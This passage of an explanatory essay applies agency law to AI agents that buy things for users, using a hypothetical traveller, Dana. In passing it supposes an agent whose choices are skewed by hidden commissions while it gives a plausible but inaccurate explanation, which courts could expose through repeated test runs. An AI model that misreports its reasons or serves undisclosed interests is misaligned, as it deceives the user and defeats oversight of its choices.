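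Employers aren't automatically liable for harm employees cause while pursuing purposes unrelated to their job, but the paper also rejects this as a reason to limit the provider's responsibility. Software rarely has purposes of its own, so nearly all its mistakes would count as part of the job.

### A false claim of authority

Section 6.10 sets out the implied warranty of authority that agents give third parties. Suppose a court decides that the $1,900 flight purchase doesn't bind Dana because the airline relied only on her password. The airline resells the seats for $1,200 and loses $700. A human assistant who had claimed authority to buy the tickets would normally owe the airline that $700, even if he had made an honest mistake, but an AI agent has no money to pay it.

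The law could let software own assets. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has shown how a limited liability company might in principle be run by software, with no human members. But the company might hold only $100, which would leave the airline no better off. Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that a program designed to care about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

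It would be simpler for the provider to give the warranty. Section 6.10 already lets people disclaim this warranty by telling the third party. A provider unwilling to guarantee its agent's authority could say so in the order, and the airline could then ask Dana to confirm the purchase.

The airline also needs to know which company to pursue. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each AI system to one or more legal persons.

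Liability is also meant to prevent harm by giving agents a reason to behave well. Kolt argues that this approach targets the wrong problem, because human agents often lack motivation while AI agents often lack competence. The threat of a lawsuit won't make a model read dates more accurately. The threat could lead the provider to test the model more thoroughly, although *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that a provider might respond by discarding its logs.

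### One error repeated across many users

If a human travel agent misunderstands "next weekend", a few clients may get the wrong tickets before someone complains. An AI agent can make the same mistake for thousands of people in one afternoon. The Australian law firm Thomsons lists scale among the reasons AI agents strain existing agency law.

Suppose 200,000 users ask one provider's agent to book a trip for next weekend, and it misreads 1% of the requests. At $1,900 each, the 2,000 wrong bookings would cost $3.8 million. Agency law treats each relationship separately, so each error might look like an understandable slip. The provider can see all 2,000 errors, which puts it in a much better position to recognize a defect.

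Agency law's duty to inform adapts well to this situation. Section 8.11 requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. If the provider counts as the agent and has received 50 complaints about bookings for the wrong weekend, it should warn other users who booked that day and may still have time to cancel.

The pattern could also make apparent authority harder for a merchant to prove. An airline that has canceled hundreds of identical bookings from the same provider's agents has less reason to believe that the next one reflects the customer's wishes.

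Lawsuits by individual users won't do much to correct such an error. Few people would hire a lawyer over $1,900, and the provider's terms may require private arbitration, ban class actions and cap its liability. Agency law has no equivalent of a product recall, so a regulator would need the power to order the provider to fix the agent and compensate everyone affected.

### Copies and updates

Dana's agent may run as several copies at once. Suppose she texts it to stop while one copy is reading her messages and another is paying for a hotel. Her revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, but only the copy reading her messages has notice.

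Organizations are a good model. If a customer tells the right bank employee to stop a payment, the bank usually can't excuse itself by showing that another employee didn't hear about it. A court could likewise treat all copies of Dana's agent as one agent, and count her message as received by all of them once the provider has had a reasonable time to pass it on, which for software should be seconds.

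Model updates are harder to compare with anything a human agent does. Suppose Dana's agent has handled three trips well, and the provider then replaces the model. The agent's name and saved preferences stay the same, but the new model may interpret her requests differently. Part of a job may also go to another model without her knowledge. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, a security filter sent most requests to an older model.

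Any authority Dana gave through past dealings should continue after the update, because it rests on her own conduct, which is still on record. But the earlier trips no longer show how well the agent performs. A human agent usually needs the principal's consent to hand the work to someone else, and a clause in the terms of service is a poor substitute for that consent. To adapt the rule, the provider could announce updates that affect purchases and have the agent ask for approval again until Dana chooses otherwise.

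### Decisions nobody can reliably explain

A human agent can explain a choice, and a lawyer can test the explanation under cross-examination. Software usually leaves a more detailed record of what it did but weaker evidence of why. Companies other than the leading developers also know little about how the models work. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that the same harmful output could result from poor testing, a risk the provider knew about, or an attempt to prevent a greater harm.

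Desai and Riedl propose using explanations to help users correct an agent both before and after it acts. An explanation could help Dana catch a wrong date, but it would be less useful for detecting a hidden commission, because an inaccurate explanation could sound as plausible as an accurate one.

Kolt observes that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible with human ones. Courts could use such experiments as evidence. In a dispute over the $2,400 hotel, an expert could rerun Dana's request 1,000 times with the original search results and 1,000 times with results ranked without regard to commissions. If the agent chose the expensive hotel 820 times in the first set and 310 times in the second, the commissions almost certainly influenced its choices, whatever reason it gave.

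The expert would need many runs because a model can respond differently to the same request. Repeated runs would also help explain why the agent got the weekend wrong. If it misread Dana's dates in 1 of 1,000 runs, she was unlucky, but 300 misreadings would point to a defect. These tests work only if the provider has kept the old model, its instructions and the search results. For AI agents, the law should require providers to keep them and rely much less on the agent's own account.

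### How much of agency law to keep

Several of these scholars disagree about what agency law is for. Kolt uses it to identify problems with an agent's superior information, unclear authority, divided loyalty and use of other agents. He doubts that the usual remedies will work on software and proposes governance based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that agents should take account of people other than their users, and visibility covers measures such as agent identifiers and activity logs.

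Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. The law can punish a human agent who hides information, but developers can build software with little opportunity to hide it. An AI agent also can't complete a purchase unless the store's systems accept the order. Desai and Riedl criticize Kolt for neglecting third parties and for proposing principles too broad to give engineers something specific to build.

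Their criticism of his remedies is fair, but they rely too heavily on the store's cooperation. Amazon, for example, had objected to Perplexity's assistant before it shopped on Amazon's ordinary web pages. A store that is willing to cooperate still can't enforce an instruction it hasn't received.

In *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001), Anthony Bellia questioned treating software as a legal agent, partly because bots did what their programs dictated, without exercising judgment. Kolt considers such descriptions out of date. Bayern's objection is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is. He argues that ordinary contract law is enough, since a person can agree in advance to be bound by what a program does.

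Bayern's approach explains why Dana owes the airline for a purchase within her instructions. It helps less when she and the airline disagree about what she agreed to in advance. She would cite her conversation with the agent, and the airline would cite the permission on its website. A court would then have to choose between her private instructions and what she had shown the airline, which is the problem that actual and apparent authority were designed to solve.

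### Rules that don't need an agent

Legislatures have made automated contracts binding without deciding whether software is an agent. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. Although the Act calls the program an agent, the comments treat it as a tool.

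The Act's 1999 comments mention that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave any adjustment to the courts. The Act makes it easy for an airline to show that an order from Dana's agent can form a contract. But apart from its rules on errors, it offers little guidance on what happens when the agent ignores her instructions.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the model law treats an automated system's action as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

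This would protect Dana from the $19,000 economy ticket, because any airline should realize the price is a mistake. It wouldn't release her from the $1,900 flights, which looked normal to the airline. Apparent authority would probably lead to the same results, so the model law keeps much of agency law's protection for both sides without requiring software to consent or believe anything.

The European Law Institute, an organization of legal scholars and practitioners, has written model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Like the UNCITRAL text, the 2025 rules start by treating the assistant's actions as the consumer's. They also call for providers to disclose conflicts of interest and let consumers set and adjust the criteria an assistant uses. Under these rules, Dana could learn about the 12% commission and tell her agent to ignore it. The rules have no legal force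 unless lawmakers adopt them.

A product liability claim against the provider doesn't depend on the agent's authority. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. That suits AI agents better than a test based only on how the product worked when it was sold.

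The directive lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and the loss of personal data. It could help someone whose agent destroyed the only copies of her family photos. It wouldn't cover Dana's $1,900, because her loss is purely financial. American product liability law generally excludes such losses too. To recover the money from the provider, she would need a claim based on their contract, consumer protection law or a duty the provider owed her as her agent.
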